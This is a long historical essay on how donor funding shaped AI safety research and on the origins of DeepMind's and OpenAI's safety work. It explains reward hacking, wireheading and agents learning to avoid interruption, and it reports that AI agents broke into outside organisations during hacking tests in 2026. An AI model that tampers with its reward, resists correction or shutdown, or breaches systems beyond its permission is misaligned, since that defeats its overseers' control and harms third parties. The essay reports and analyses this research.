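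The largest count of this kind is a literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. Each paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search found 2,666 papers, and they added another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They then dropped papers that didn't focus on AI, didn't give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, about one in seven.

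Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes research on explaining opaque models, and the third with mistakes in specifying what a system is for. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", held theoretical work on machines that modify themselves or interfere with their own rewards, along with the few papers on existential risk. The most common kind of paper developed and tested algorithms, while about a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs instead of experiments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that people shouldn't equate it with preventing extinction.

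This is strong evidence that reliability research is broad and that many people do it without mentioning superintelligence. The relative sizes of the groups are less certain. Statisticians call a method "robust" if bad data has little effect on its results, so a search for that word will find many papers on noise. The search also left out online forums and most preprints (papers posted before peer review), and a large part of the alignment literature appears only there. But some alignment work falls outside the smallest group. The review puts papers on the mismatch between a machine's goals and human preferences under "lack of control enforcement", which ranks fourth of the eight.

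The review also doesn't show who made the research happen, because it records each author's employer but not the source of the money. It finds growth since 2016 and attributes this partly to the spread of deep learning, but the grants began to pay out at the same time. The 11 works from which it followed citations even include the research priorities document that accompanied FLI's open letter. Finding out how much reliability research the donors prompted would require checking the acknowledgements of all 383 papers.

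### Does research with other aims help?

Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate how much academics contribute to the harder problem, the control of very advanced AI, while working on something else. He started with between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. To find the share of their work that helps, he used

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of academic AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes present systems safer. CS is the fraction of capability research that also helps present safety, and SL is the fraction of present safety research that will help with very advanced AI. He then assumed that a unit of this incidental work is worth 80% less than a unit aimed directly at the problem. He concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the effective altruism community's, though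 he had little confidence in the exact figures.

The conclusion follows even if SR is small. A survey of the field that Leech cites found about 110 researchers who published on the subject in 2019, most of them in or near that community. If an academic doing relevant work contributes a fifth as much as one of those researchers, 84,000 academics match all 110 once SR reaches 0.65%, or about one part in 150. Leech left out industry, which he put at about a tenth of academia's size by number of papers, and every subject outside technical AI. He also ignored academia's advantages, such as its many senior researchers who can train students.

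The first reply, from the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, disputed the 80% discount. He wrote that alignment probably requires focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. He guessed that the community around effective altruism did about 70% of the work, weighted by its value, which implies a far steeper discount. If 5% of academic AI research is relevant (an invented figure), that amounts to 4,200 people. If they produce 30% of the value and the 110 specialists produce 70%, each academic produces about 1% as much as a specialist. Under Leech's discount, the same academics would together produce nearly eight times as much as the specialists.

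No one has measured the discount, but there are some hints. Leech listed nine notable academic contributions over roughly two decades, including adversarial training and a method for inferring a person's goals from behaviour, but judged two pieces of work from the safety community in 2019 alone to be more significant than any of them. Shlegeris pointed out that this judgement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two groups contribute about equally. Another reader compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. That reader still expected people outside the movement to do more of the work in future, more plausibly in industry than in universities.

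Headcounts from 2020 can't directly show what would have happened without the grants, because the grants may have led some of those academics to take up their subject. But the FLI round was far too small to have created a research population of tens of thousands, so Leech's estimate supports the view that most academic reliability research would have existed anyway. The value of that research for alignment depends almost entirely on how heavily one discounts it, and informed people's discounts differ by a factor of about twenty.

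### Could governments have replaced the donors?

Governments can pay for research that firms have no reason to fund, and two American agencies showed an interest while the grants were getting under way. On 28 August 2015, eight weeks after FLI announced its winners, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of academic computer science, invited proposals on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Its *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) asked for ways to measure uncertainty about a system's performance, diagnose and repair faults, and keep a system behaving as intended after deployment, including when it learns or modifies itself. These topics overlapped considerably with FLI's call for proposals.

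The overlap was deliberate, as Russell had argued for including language similar to FLI's, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the grant competition had also played a part. If only the grants had been missing, there would still have been a letter and probably an invitation from NSF, but without the donors or the ideas there might have been neither. The case therefore weakens the claim that the grants were necessary, but it is poor evidence that progress in deep learning alone would have led NSF to act.

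The invitation also brought no new money. NSF stated that proposals would compete with all others for the existing budget of its Robust Intelligence programme. Any project that won because of the letter displaced another, so the letter could only redirect funding. NSF did stay interested, and its later programme *Smart and Autonomous Systems* supported research on robots, self-driving vehicles and other physical systems that can assess their own capabilities and limits.

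DARPA offered much more money. It began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and started the planned four years of research in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes 11 teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. One of the 11, led by the company Charles River Analytics, had a contract worth close to $8 million (Daigle, 2017, *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*), which was more than the whole FLI round.

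DARPA's stated motives for the programme were military. An intelligence analyst needs to know why software has flagged a video, and a soldier who directs an autonomous vehicle needs to know when to trust it. Open Philanthropy thought the programme might be related to the press attention around FLI's competition but had no specific information about a causal link. The long history of explanation research and the obvious military use are enough to explain the programme without such a link. Of all the government-funded research in this period, DARPA's is the most likely to have happened without donors.

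But the programme served the reliability strand much better than the alignment strand. DARPA judged its systems by how they affected users' understanding, trust and task performance. An explanation can help an analyst catch a false alarm without revealing whether a far more capable machine is pursuing the wrong goal. Some techniques for looking inside networks may serve both purposes, and on Leech's reasoning that overlap is worth counting, but DARPA had no reason to choose projects for it.

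NSF eventually funded a programme with safety as its main subject in 2023. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* supports research on making learning systems robust to extreme events and on monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. It was a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The programme was the government's most direct equivalent to the FLI round of eight years earlier, and it still involved one of the same donors.

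### The summer of 2026

Recent events suggest roughly when demand for safety research might have extended to the goals of capable systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during its own tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic reported that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

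These failures belong to the alignment strand at least as much as to reliability, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers is capable but does something its operators didn't want, whereas an image classifier that fails at night lacks the ability to do its job. The companies' response suggests that such visible failures can make even fierce competitors give up training time, as we would expect if the demand argument is right.

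They came 11 years after the FLI round, though. Companies had commercial reasons to pay for some alignment work before then, because customers want a chatbot that follows instructions, so demand could have prompted research before 2026. That year is more like the point when failures became serious enough to interrupt the development of the most advanced systems. Without the donors, that point might have come earlier, if less safety research had meant worse accidents, or later, if fewer people had been building such systems.

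Neither company shows what would have happened without donors, because Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant and Anthropic has roots in the safety community. Both had staff who had spent years thinking about machines that pursue the wrong goals. A company without such staff could still have stopped a training run in August 2026, but finding out why its agents had misbehaved would have been harder. Training new researchers would have taken years, since a doctoral student who took up the question that month would finish in about 2031.

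## How independent of the money were the 2016 research agendas?

In June and July 2016, four groups of researchers published papers on how AI systems could pursue the wrong goals and how people might prevent or correct this. Commercial demand can't easily explain the timing, because no product on sale in 2016 was capable enough to resist being switched off. Each paper had some tie to donors who worried about AI risk. In one case the tie was a $50,000 grant to a single co-author, and in another it was an employer that relied on donations.

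### From a superintelligence to a cleaning robot

The best known of the papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues, is about accidents. The paper defines an accident as a case where someone has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and a badly designed AI system does something harmful and unexpected instead. This excludes deliberate misuse. The paper also sets aside privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI, which it treats as important related subjects.

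They described five problems and illustrated each with a fictional robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designer rewarded cleaning and never mentioned vases.
- Reward hacking: if the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, it can switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. The office staff could tell it which is which, but they can't answer a question about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers.
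- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking occur when the designer has specified the wrong objective. Scalable oversight matters when the designer knows the right objective but can't practically check it often. Safe exploration and distributional shift are problems even with a correct objective, because the system is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

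Amodei and colleagues' treatment of side effects shows how they changed the older argument. A robot rewarded only for moving a box has no incentive to avoid a vase in its path, just as Bostrom's paperclip machine has no incentive to preserve the Earth, but anyone can study the robot in a simulation. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still break many other things in the room, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the environment.

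"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first considers a naive way to limit a robot's side effects, which is to penalise it for any difference between the room's current state and its initial state. The robot would then resist every change, including those that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

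Another option is to penalise the robot's power to affect its surroundings. Information theory has a measure of this called empowerment, but it measures how precise the robot's control is rather than how large its effects are. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, since the robot can either press it or not. A robot that minimises empowerment might also smash the vase so that it can't smash it later.

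None of this requires a belief in superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and they cited two critics who had said so. They instead proposed experiments, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing whether it could judge its own accuracy on noisy or accented speech. They also proposed building a set of toy worlds with varied traps that would be disastrous for a careless learner but avoidable for a careful one.

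The ideas still came largely from the people who worried about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues noted that Stuart Armstrong of FHI had informally discussed side effects in 2012 under the heading of "low impact" agents. They described reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which a machine tampers with its own reward. MIRI had studied wireheading, at what Amodei and colleagues considered a more philosophical level. They also said that informal writings by two of the co-authors, Christiano and Steinhardt, had inspired parts of the paper.

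### The other papers of that summer

In inverse reinforcement learning, an established way to teach a machine a goal, the machine watches a person and infers what the person is trying to achieve. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in the simplest use of this method. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee each morning might conclude that it should want coffee itself. Second, the robot only watches, whereas a person who wanted to teach it would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

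"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches her act. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it.

In their example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot then infers only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns 1.00, and the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each,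 worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. So behaving like an expert, as the older method assumes people do, isn't always the best way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions.

A machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid correction. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, even though its designers consider fetching more important.

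Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat each interruption as a temporary override, and to have the robot learn as if no further override will ever come. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Let r be the latest reward, γ a discount on future rewards, and Q(s′, a′) the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next situation s′. One common method, Q-learning, updates its estimates toward

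r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which uses the best available next action, whatever the robot really does. Interruptions don't bias this rule in the long run, provided that the robot still gets to try everything often enough. Another method, Sarsa, updates toward r + γ Q(s′, a′) for the action the robot actually takes, including any that a human forces on it, so interruptions do affect what it learns. A small change to Sarsa fixes the problem.

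They also proved that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, can have the same property. They offered this as a counter-example to the claim that a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown. The counter-example is limited because they didn't know whether a similar fix exists for every learning algorithm. MIRI presented the paper as a new approach to corrigibility, which means that a system helps its operators correct it instead of resisting them.

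In MIRI's own agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor (2016) and three colleagues set out eight research topics. These included how a system could notice that its training examples fit more than one rule, how people could supervise it in an informed way, and what kind of objective would discourage large side effects. This was a change for MIRI, which had relied on formal logic. It also brought the agenda close to that of Amodei and colleagues, which included side effects and oversight too.

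### Who paid the authors

| Paper | Authors and employers | Funding | Other ties to safety donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Amodei, Olah and Mané (Google Brain); Schulman (OpenAI); Steinhardt (Stanford); Christiano (Berkeley) | Salaries at Google and OpenAI; an FLI grant for Christiano | Amodei and Steinhardt advised Open Philanthropy; Steinhardt had an FLI education grant |
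| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (Berkeley) | DARPA, NSF, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, FLI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Open Philanthropy was the centre's main funder |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | Orseau (Google DeepMind); Armstrong (FHI and MIRI) | Orseau's salary; a donor-named fellowship for Armstrong | Donors supported FHI and MIRI |
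| *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* | Taylor and three colleagues (MIRI) | MIRI's donors, including FLI | Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016 |

Christiano's work is the clearest case of FLI money supporting *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues state that FLI grant 2015-143898 supported him. He was a doctoral student at the time, and he did a minority of his work on the paper at OpenAI and as a contractor for Theiss Research. The Future of Life Institute's database entry for his project, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists a recommended award of $50,000, less than 1% of the FLI round.

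Christiano proposed that a machine should act as its human operator would have acted if she had made the decision herself. But the machine may predict her decision wrongly, and the subject may be too complex for her to judge without help. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, describes Christiano's approach to each difficulty. The operator would review only the decisions from which the machine would learn the most, and a less capable AI system would help her assess a more capable one, which could then help her assess its successor. This is very close to the scalable oversight problem in *Concrete Problems*, so the grant did pay for thinking that bears directly on one of the five topics. FLI took some credit for such work, and for Russell's research on inverse reinforcement learning, in its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017).

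Steinhardt's grant doesn't appear in the acknowledgements, probably because it had nothing to do with the paper. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists an $88,050 award to him to support the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition, where Christiano taught a course on AI and values. The acknowledgements therefore don't show this connection between two of the authors and the same donor.

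Amodei and Steinhardt's advisory work is a different kind of tie, because the influence ran mostly from the researchers to the funder. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers also affected the FLI round. They heard that some applicants were confused about overhead costs, worried about who sat on the review panel, or unhappy that FLI had cut the average grant to fund more projects. Open Philanthropy passed this on to FLI and thought FLI's communication with applicants improved as a result. Open Philanthropy doesn't name the advisers involved. Amodei also sat on the review panel.

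By June 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, Amodei and his colleagues and the donors already knew each other well. The paper thanks 29 people by name for feedback or discussion. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, worked at Open Philanthropy. Another, Daniel Dewey, had helped run the Future of Life Institute (FLI) competition and later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Victoria Krakovna, who gave detailed feedback, co-founded FLI. Most of the others were AI researchers, including several senior people at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Amodei and his colleagues also thanked Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, for encouraging them to publish.

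### Would the papers have appeared anyway?

An acknowledgement shows that a grant supported an author, but not that the author needed it. To judge that, it helps to know who was paying the author's salary and what the author had worked on before.

The evidence strongly suggests that *Concrete Problems* didn't need the grants. Google employed three of the six authors, including both lead authors, Amodei and Olah. Schulman worked at OpenAI, which received its Open Philanthropy grant nine months after the paper came out. Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and *Concrete Problems* names no safety grant that paid for his part. Christiano had started his blog *AI Control* by 2015, when FLI's winners had barely begun to spend their money. He could also have contributed without the $50,000, though perhaps with less time. If only the grants of 2015–17 were removed, the paper would probably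 still have come out in 2016, at worst with a thinner section on scalable oversight.

The money could have mattered more by making safety research respectable. A company's researchers need its permission to publish, and a paper on AI accidents might have looked embarrassing to Google if the subject had still seemed eccentric. Open Philanthropy lists greater perceived legitimacy for safety research among the benefits of the FLI round. But the open letter, which the founders of Google's DeepMind signed, came before Musk's gift. Safety research would therefore have gained most of its new respectability without the grants, and nobody at Google Brain has publicly credited them for the decision to publish.

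Having no donors at all would have affected the paper more. OpenAI would have lacked its founding gifts, so Schulman would have worked elsewhere, and FHI and MIRI would have done much less of the earlier research that Amodei and colleagues drew on. Google would still have paid its three researchers. A similar paper could still have appeared, but it would probably have leaned further toward safe exploration and distributional shift, which already had a large technical literature. If the ideas had been missing too, it is hard to see why anyone at Google would have put side effects and reward hacking at the top of a list.

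*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had so many funders that no single grant looks essential. Russell had published on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, and he had voiced concern about AI's goals before FLI had any money to give. The project's military funding came from a DARPA programme on complexity in science and a separate contract with DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. Hadfield-Menell also had an NSF fellowship, which gave him some independence in choosing a subject. In 2015 FLI announced that its grant winners included a Berkeley project on learning human preferences from behaviour. Even so, the money seems to have helped people do somewhat sooner, or more fully, what they were already inclined to do.

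The Berkeley centre appears among the funders, but its money can have helped only with the later stages of the work, not with the original idea. Amodei and colleagues cited the cooperative game in their June paper, and the centre announced its launch grant only in August. The centre's name may have entered the acknowledgements in a later revision. Open Philanthropy's grant to the centre could still have had a large effect on what the same group did next.

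*Safely Interruptible Agents* has the weakest link to the 2015–17 grants. DeepMind paid Orseau's salary. Armstrong was the Alexander Tamas Fellow in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at FHI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016). Orseau and Armstrong thank Tamas and people at FHI, MIRI and DeepMind, but they mention no grant from FLI or Open Philanthropy. Armstrong had been working on related ideas since at least 2010, when FHI published his report on how to make a machine indifferent to certain changes. The paper would almost certainly have appeared without the grants. Without any donors at all, however, Armstrong would have lost his fellowship, and DeepMind might have had no outside partner for this work. Armstrong remarked at the time that few people in machine learning were aware of such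 problems.

MIRI's agenda depended completely on donors but only slightly on these particular grants. MIRI received about $250,000 for its own research from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) round. Over three years, that is roughly $83,000 a year, or about 8% of MIRI's annual budget, which Open Philanthropy put at about $1 million in 2015. The funded project was also closer to MIRI's existing interests than to the new agenda. In the project description published by FLI, MIRI planned to build toy models and formal foundations, including an improved model of a corrigible agent.

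MIRI finished the agenda before receiving its first grant from Open Philanthropy, but may have written it with such a grant in mind. Open Philanthropy had complained that the field lacked machine-learning expertise, which gave an institute that hoped for its support an obvious reason to turn toward machine learning. Deep learning's progress was also a sufficient reason, and Taylor and her colleagues could have acted on both. If the prospect of money did play a part, it redirected people who would have worked on alignment anyway.

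These four papers were not independent discoveries, though. Amodei and colleagues thank Orseau, Hadfield-Menell and Taylor, who each led one of the other three papers, and cite two of those papers. Armstrong belonged to both FHI and MIRI. In a group this closely connected, each person had other employers, funders and collaborators to turn to, so losing one grant would have changed little. But several of the papers might not have been written without whatever had brought the group together.

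Wiener's and Good's warnings had not started a research field, and neither did a 1994 paper by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni. They called for research on how to formalise Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm a human. They were respected academics who didn't need a safety donor to publish, and Amodei and colleagues cite their paper as a forerunner. By 2016 learning systems were far more capable, and companies and funders were ready to employ people who took up the problems. The grants may therefore have done more to help readers of *Concrete Problems* work on its problems than to help its authors write it.

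### Did the agenda change what people worked on?

Researchers have cited *Concrete Problems* thousands of times, and even its critics treat it as a standard reference. The high count shows that the paper gave people a common vocabulary, but it is much weaker evidence of how many of them changed direction. Someone who has spent years on robust image classifiers can cite the paper in an opening sentence to explain why robustness matters, then do the research she had already planned.

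Better evidence comes from people who took up the proposals in *Concrete Problems*. In November 2017, Jan Leike and seven colleagues at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds in which a learning system can fail in specific ways. They cover side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration, distributional shift and the interruption problem that Orseau and Armstrong had studied. They closely resemble the toy worlds that Amodei and colleagues had asked for. But three of the eight researchers, Krakovna, Legg and Orseau, had commented on the draft of *Concrete Problems*, so the agenda's influence is clearest among people who were already close to it.

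The agenda also drew attention to some kinds of failure and away from others. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare three of the agenda's five problems with failures of deployed systems. They argue that Amodei and colleagues focused too much on whether a machine departs from its designer's intent and too little on the organisations and people around it.

One of Raji and Dobbe's cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could have reviewed their drivers' behavior but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have taken back control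 at any moment, but he had come to rely too heavily on the car's Autopilot and did nothing. Raji and Dobbe see in this crash a gap in research on interruptible machines, since even a perfect off switch doesn't help if the person beside it doesn't know when to use it.

Raji and Dobbe's other examples concern who bears the harm and what data a system learns from. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe object to treating this harm as an innocent side effect, because Netflix had a commercial interest in the data. A cancer hospital in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool that used IBM's Watson system to recommend treatments. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool learned from guidelines and journal articles. It failed to adjust when doctors revised the treatment of lung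 cancer after promising results in four patients, and no physician trusted it enough to use it on real patients.

The criticism is fair as far as these cases go. A better reward function wouldn't have made Uber's managers monitor their drivers. But Amodei and colleagues chose problems whose technical solutions might also work for much more capable systems, and a study of crashes from 2016 and 2018 can't show whether that was a mistake. If, without donors, public failures had been the main source of research problems, the first widely read agenda might have looked more like Raji and Dobbe's, with more on management, training data and the people a system affects, and less on systems that exploit flaws in their objectives.

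## Would DeepMind and OpenAI have set up safety teams anyway?

By March 2017, both DeepMind and OpenAI employed researchers who worked mainly on safety. Someone who wanted to work on the problems in *Concrete Problems* could now hope for a salary from one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, as well as from a small charity or a university. OpenAI depended on donors far more than DeepMind did, because it began as a charity, while investors and then Google funded DeepMind.

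### DeepMind's founders and the sale to Google

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), concerns idealised agents that learn to perform as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run them, because they need unlimited computing power, but they allow exact statements about extreme intelligence. Legg and the researcher Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

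Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. The formula doesn't require the rewards to be good for anyone, so a machine could score very highly and still pursue a goal that people would hate. Legg also discussed in the thesis the wider implications of superintelligent machines and whether they deserved more study.

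In *Interview with Shane Legg*, an early, undated interview, Despres asked Legg about his current work, and Legg listed the safety of advanced AI alongside financial markets and learning algorithms. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reports that in a longer 2011 interview with LessWrong, the website of Yudkowsky's circle, he said human extinction would probably occur eventually and technology would likely play a part. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

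When the LessWrong interviewer also asked how much money the problem needed, Legg said much more, but that money alone would probably do little because the main obstacle was cultural. He expected people to take the risks more seriously as AI advanced. This was four years before the FLI round, so he had no reason to defend or belittle the grants. According to TIME, he would often raise the arrival of human-level AI and its dangers with people to see how they reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", and he thought being comfortable with it was an important quality.

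Legg's concern therefore didn't depend on the grants of 2015–17, but it had some connection to earlier donors and their ideas. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had awarded him a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars, and he was talking to Yudkowsky's readers by 2011. Nobody can say whether he would have worried as much without those donors and ideas.

DeepMind's founders acted on such concerns when they sold the company. Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* broke the news on 26 January 2014, a year before Musk gave FLI his $10 million. NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* described Google's promise of a safety and ethics board as an unusual condition of the purchase. Three years later, The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* quoted Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. He had not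 seen the details of the negotiations, but he believed that Google's offer wasn't the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. If he was right, the founders gave up money for a safety measure before FLI or Open Philanthropy had offered anyone a grant.

Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes a contract behind the promise, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the sale told him that senior London barristers drafted it. The agreement would give an ethics board control of DeepMind's core technology if the company ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. A second anonymous source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. According to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Suleyman was the founder most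 eager to press Google for it. So the pressure didn't come from Legg alone, or only from fear of superintelligence.

The board is better evidence of motive than of results. Hassabis told reporters in January 2016 that DeepMind had convened it and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later, The Guardian couldn't find out who sat on it or whether it had formally met. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from 2026, argues that the conditions of the sale have failed, because Google has agreed to let the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The board was a way to control technology, and a company can have one without paying anyone to study alignment, so the case that DeepMind would have funded research anyway has to rest on the researchers it hired.

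### DeepMind's first safety researchers

In 2016, Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group. The reporter couldn't establish when DeepMind had formed the group, but Krakovna announced on Twitter that she had "just joined" it, so it already existed when she arrived. Orseau, a DeepMind employee, and Armstrong had published their paper on interruptible agents that June. DeepMind was therefore paying for alignment research by mid-2016, perhaps before the group had a name.

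According to NZEdge, Legg led the safety work himself, including the research that journalists called a "big red button" for switching off misbehaving machines. He also co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The motive for the work therefore came from inside the company, from a founder who chose much of its research direction, and Google paid the salaries.

The recruits had more outside ties. Krakovna had co-founded FLI. Leike was a research associate at FHI and said he studied how to design or learn a good objective for a machine. Ortega had a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and had applied information theory to decision-making. Business Insider mentioned no link between him and a donor-backed institute.

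These ties are easy to overrate, because DeepMind could also look for staff outside the donor-backed institutes. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had worked as an engineer at Google, so donors hadn't paid for the training that made her employable. Leike had written his doctorate under Hutter, who had worked with Legg on a definition of intelligence, and DeepMind could easily have found him through that connection. The institutes did give people like Krakovna and Leike colleagues who shared an unusual interest, and may have led them to make a career of a private worry.

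Very little of this would have been different without the grants of 2015–17. Legg would still have worried about AI, Google would still have funded DeepMind, and Krakovna would still have co-founded FLI, which opened before Musk gave it any money. FHI would still have existed too, since Open Philanthropy made its first general grant to it in March 2017, after Leike had joined DeepMind. The grants may have made safety a more respectable subject for new computer science PhDs to choose. But DeepMind would almost certainly have had a safety group by the end of 2016, at worst with different people in it.

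If there had never been any donors, DeepMind might have had more trouble getting started, because it found its first investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference he funded. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the conference, the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute organised. According to Hodson, the talk he gave there in August 2010 was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel. DeepMind then raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

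Thiel's money was an investment, not a gift. He had said the year before that his biggest fear was that advanced AI would take too long to arrive, so he wasn't paying to make it safe. Without the donors, he could still have invested, but the conference might not have happened, and Hassabis would have had to reach Thiel or someone like him another way. He probably would have managed it. He had planned since his twenties to build intelligent machines and had spent a year pursuing that one meeting, so he was unlikely to give up if he missed it. By 2013, DeepMind had plenty of cash, and both Google and Facebook wanted to buy it.

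The safety group would probably be smaller and start later in this scenario. FHI would lack the fellowship that paid Armstrong, and there would be no FLI where Krakovna could meet others who shared her concern. Legg could still recruit Hutter's students and ordinary machine learning researchers.

DeepMind would probably have been founded even without the ideas. Hassabis traced his ambition to chess, video games and neuroscience. In 1997, before MIRI existed, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human player of Go. Suleyman might still have asked for an ethics board, since he cared about several kinds of risk. Whether the company would have studied machines with the wrong goals depends on whether Legg would have come to worry about them through his own mathematics. He might have, because his definition of intelligence clearly separates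 ability from purpose.

### Why OpenAI's founders wanted another laboratory

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's origins became public because Musk sued his co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman for allegedly betraying the organisation's charitable mission. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he sought more than $130 billion and that the trial opened in California in April 2026. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the correspondence released before the trial, and *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field) describes the exhibits one by one. Lawyers chose the exhibits to support arguments about ownership and control, so we can learn more from them about money than about research. However, the founders wrote these messages before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out.

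The first surviving proposal for OpenAI is an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015, before FLI's reviewers had chosen the grant winners. Altman thought people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of non-profit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

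A month later, Altman proposed that a group of seven to ten researchers build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. He wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement". Five people would govern the technology: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Moskovitz. Musk agreed to everything. Moskovitz was Open Philanthropy's main donor, and Altman had him in mind almost two years before Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant arrived, so it is hard to isolate the effect of that one grant.

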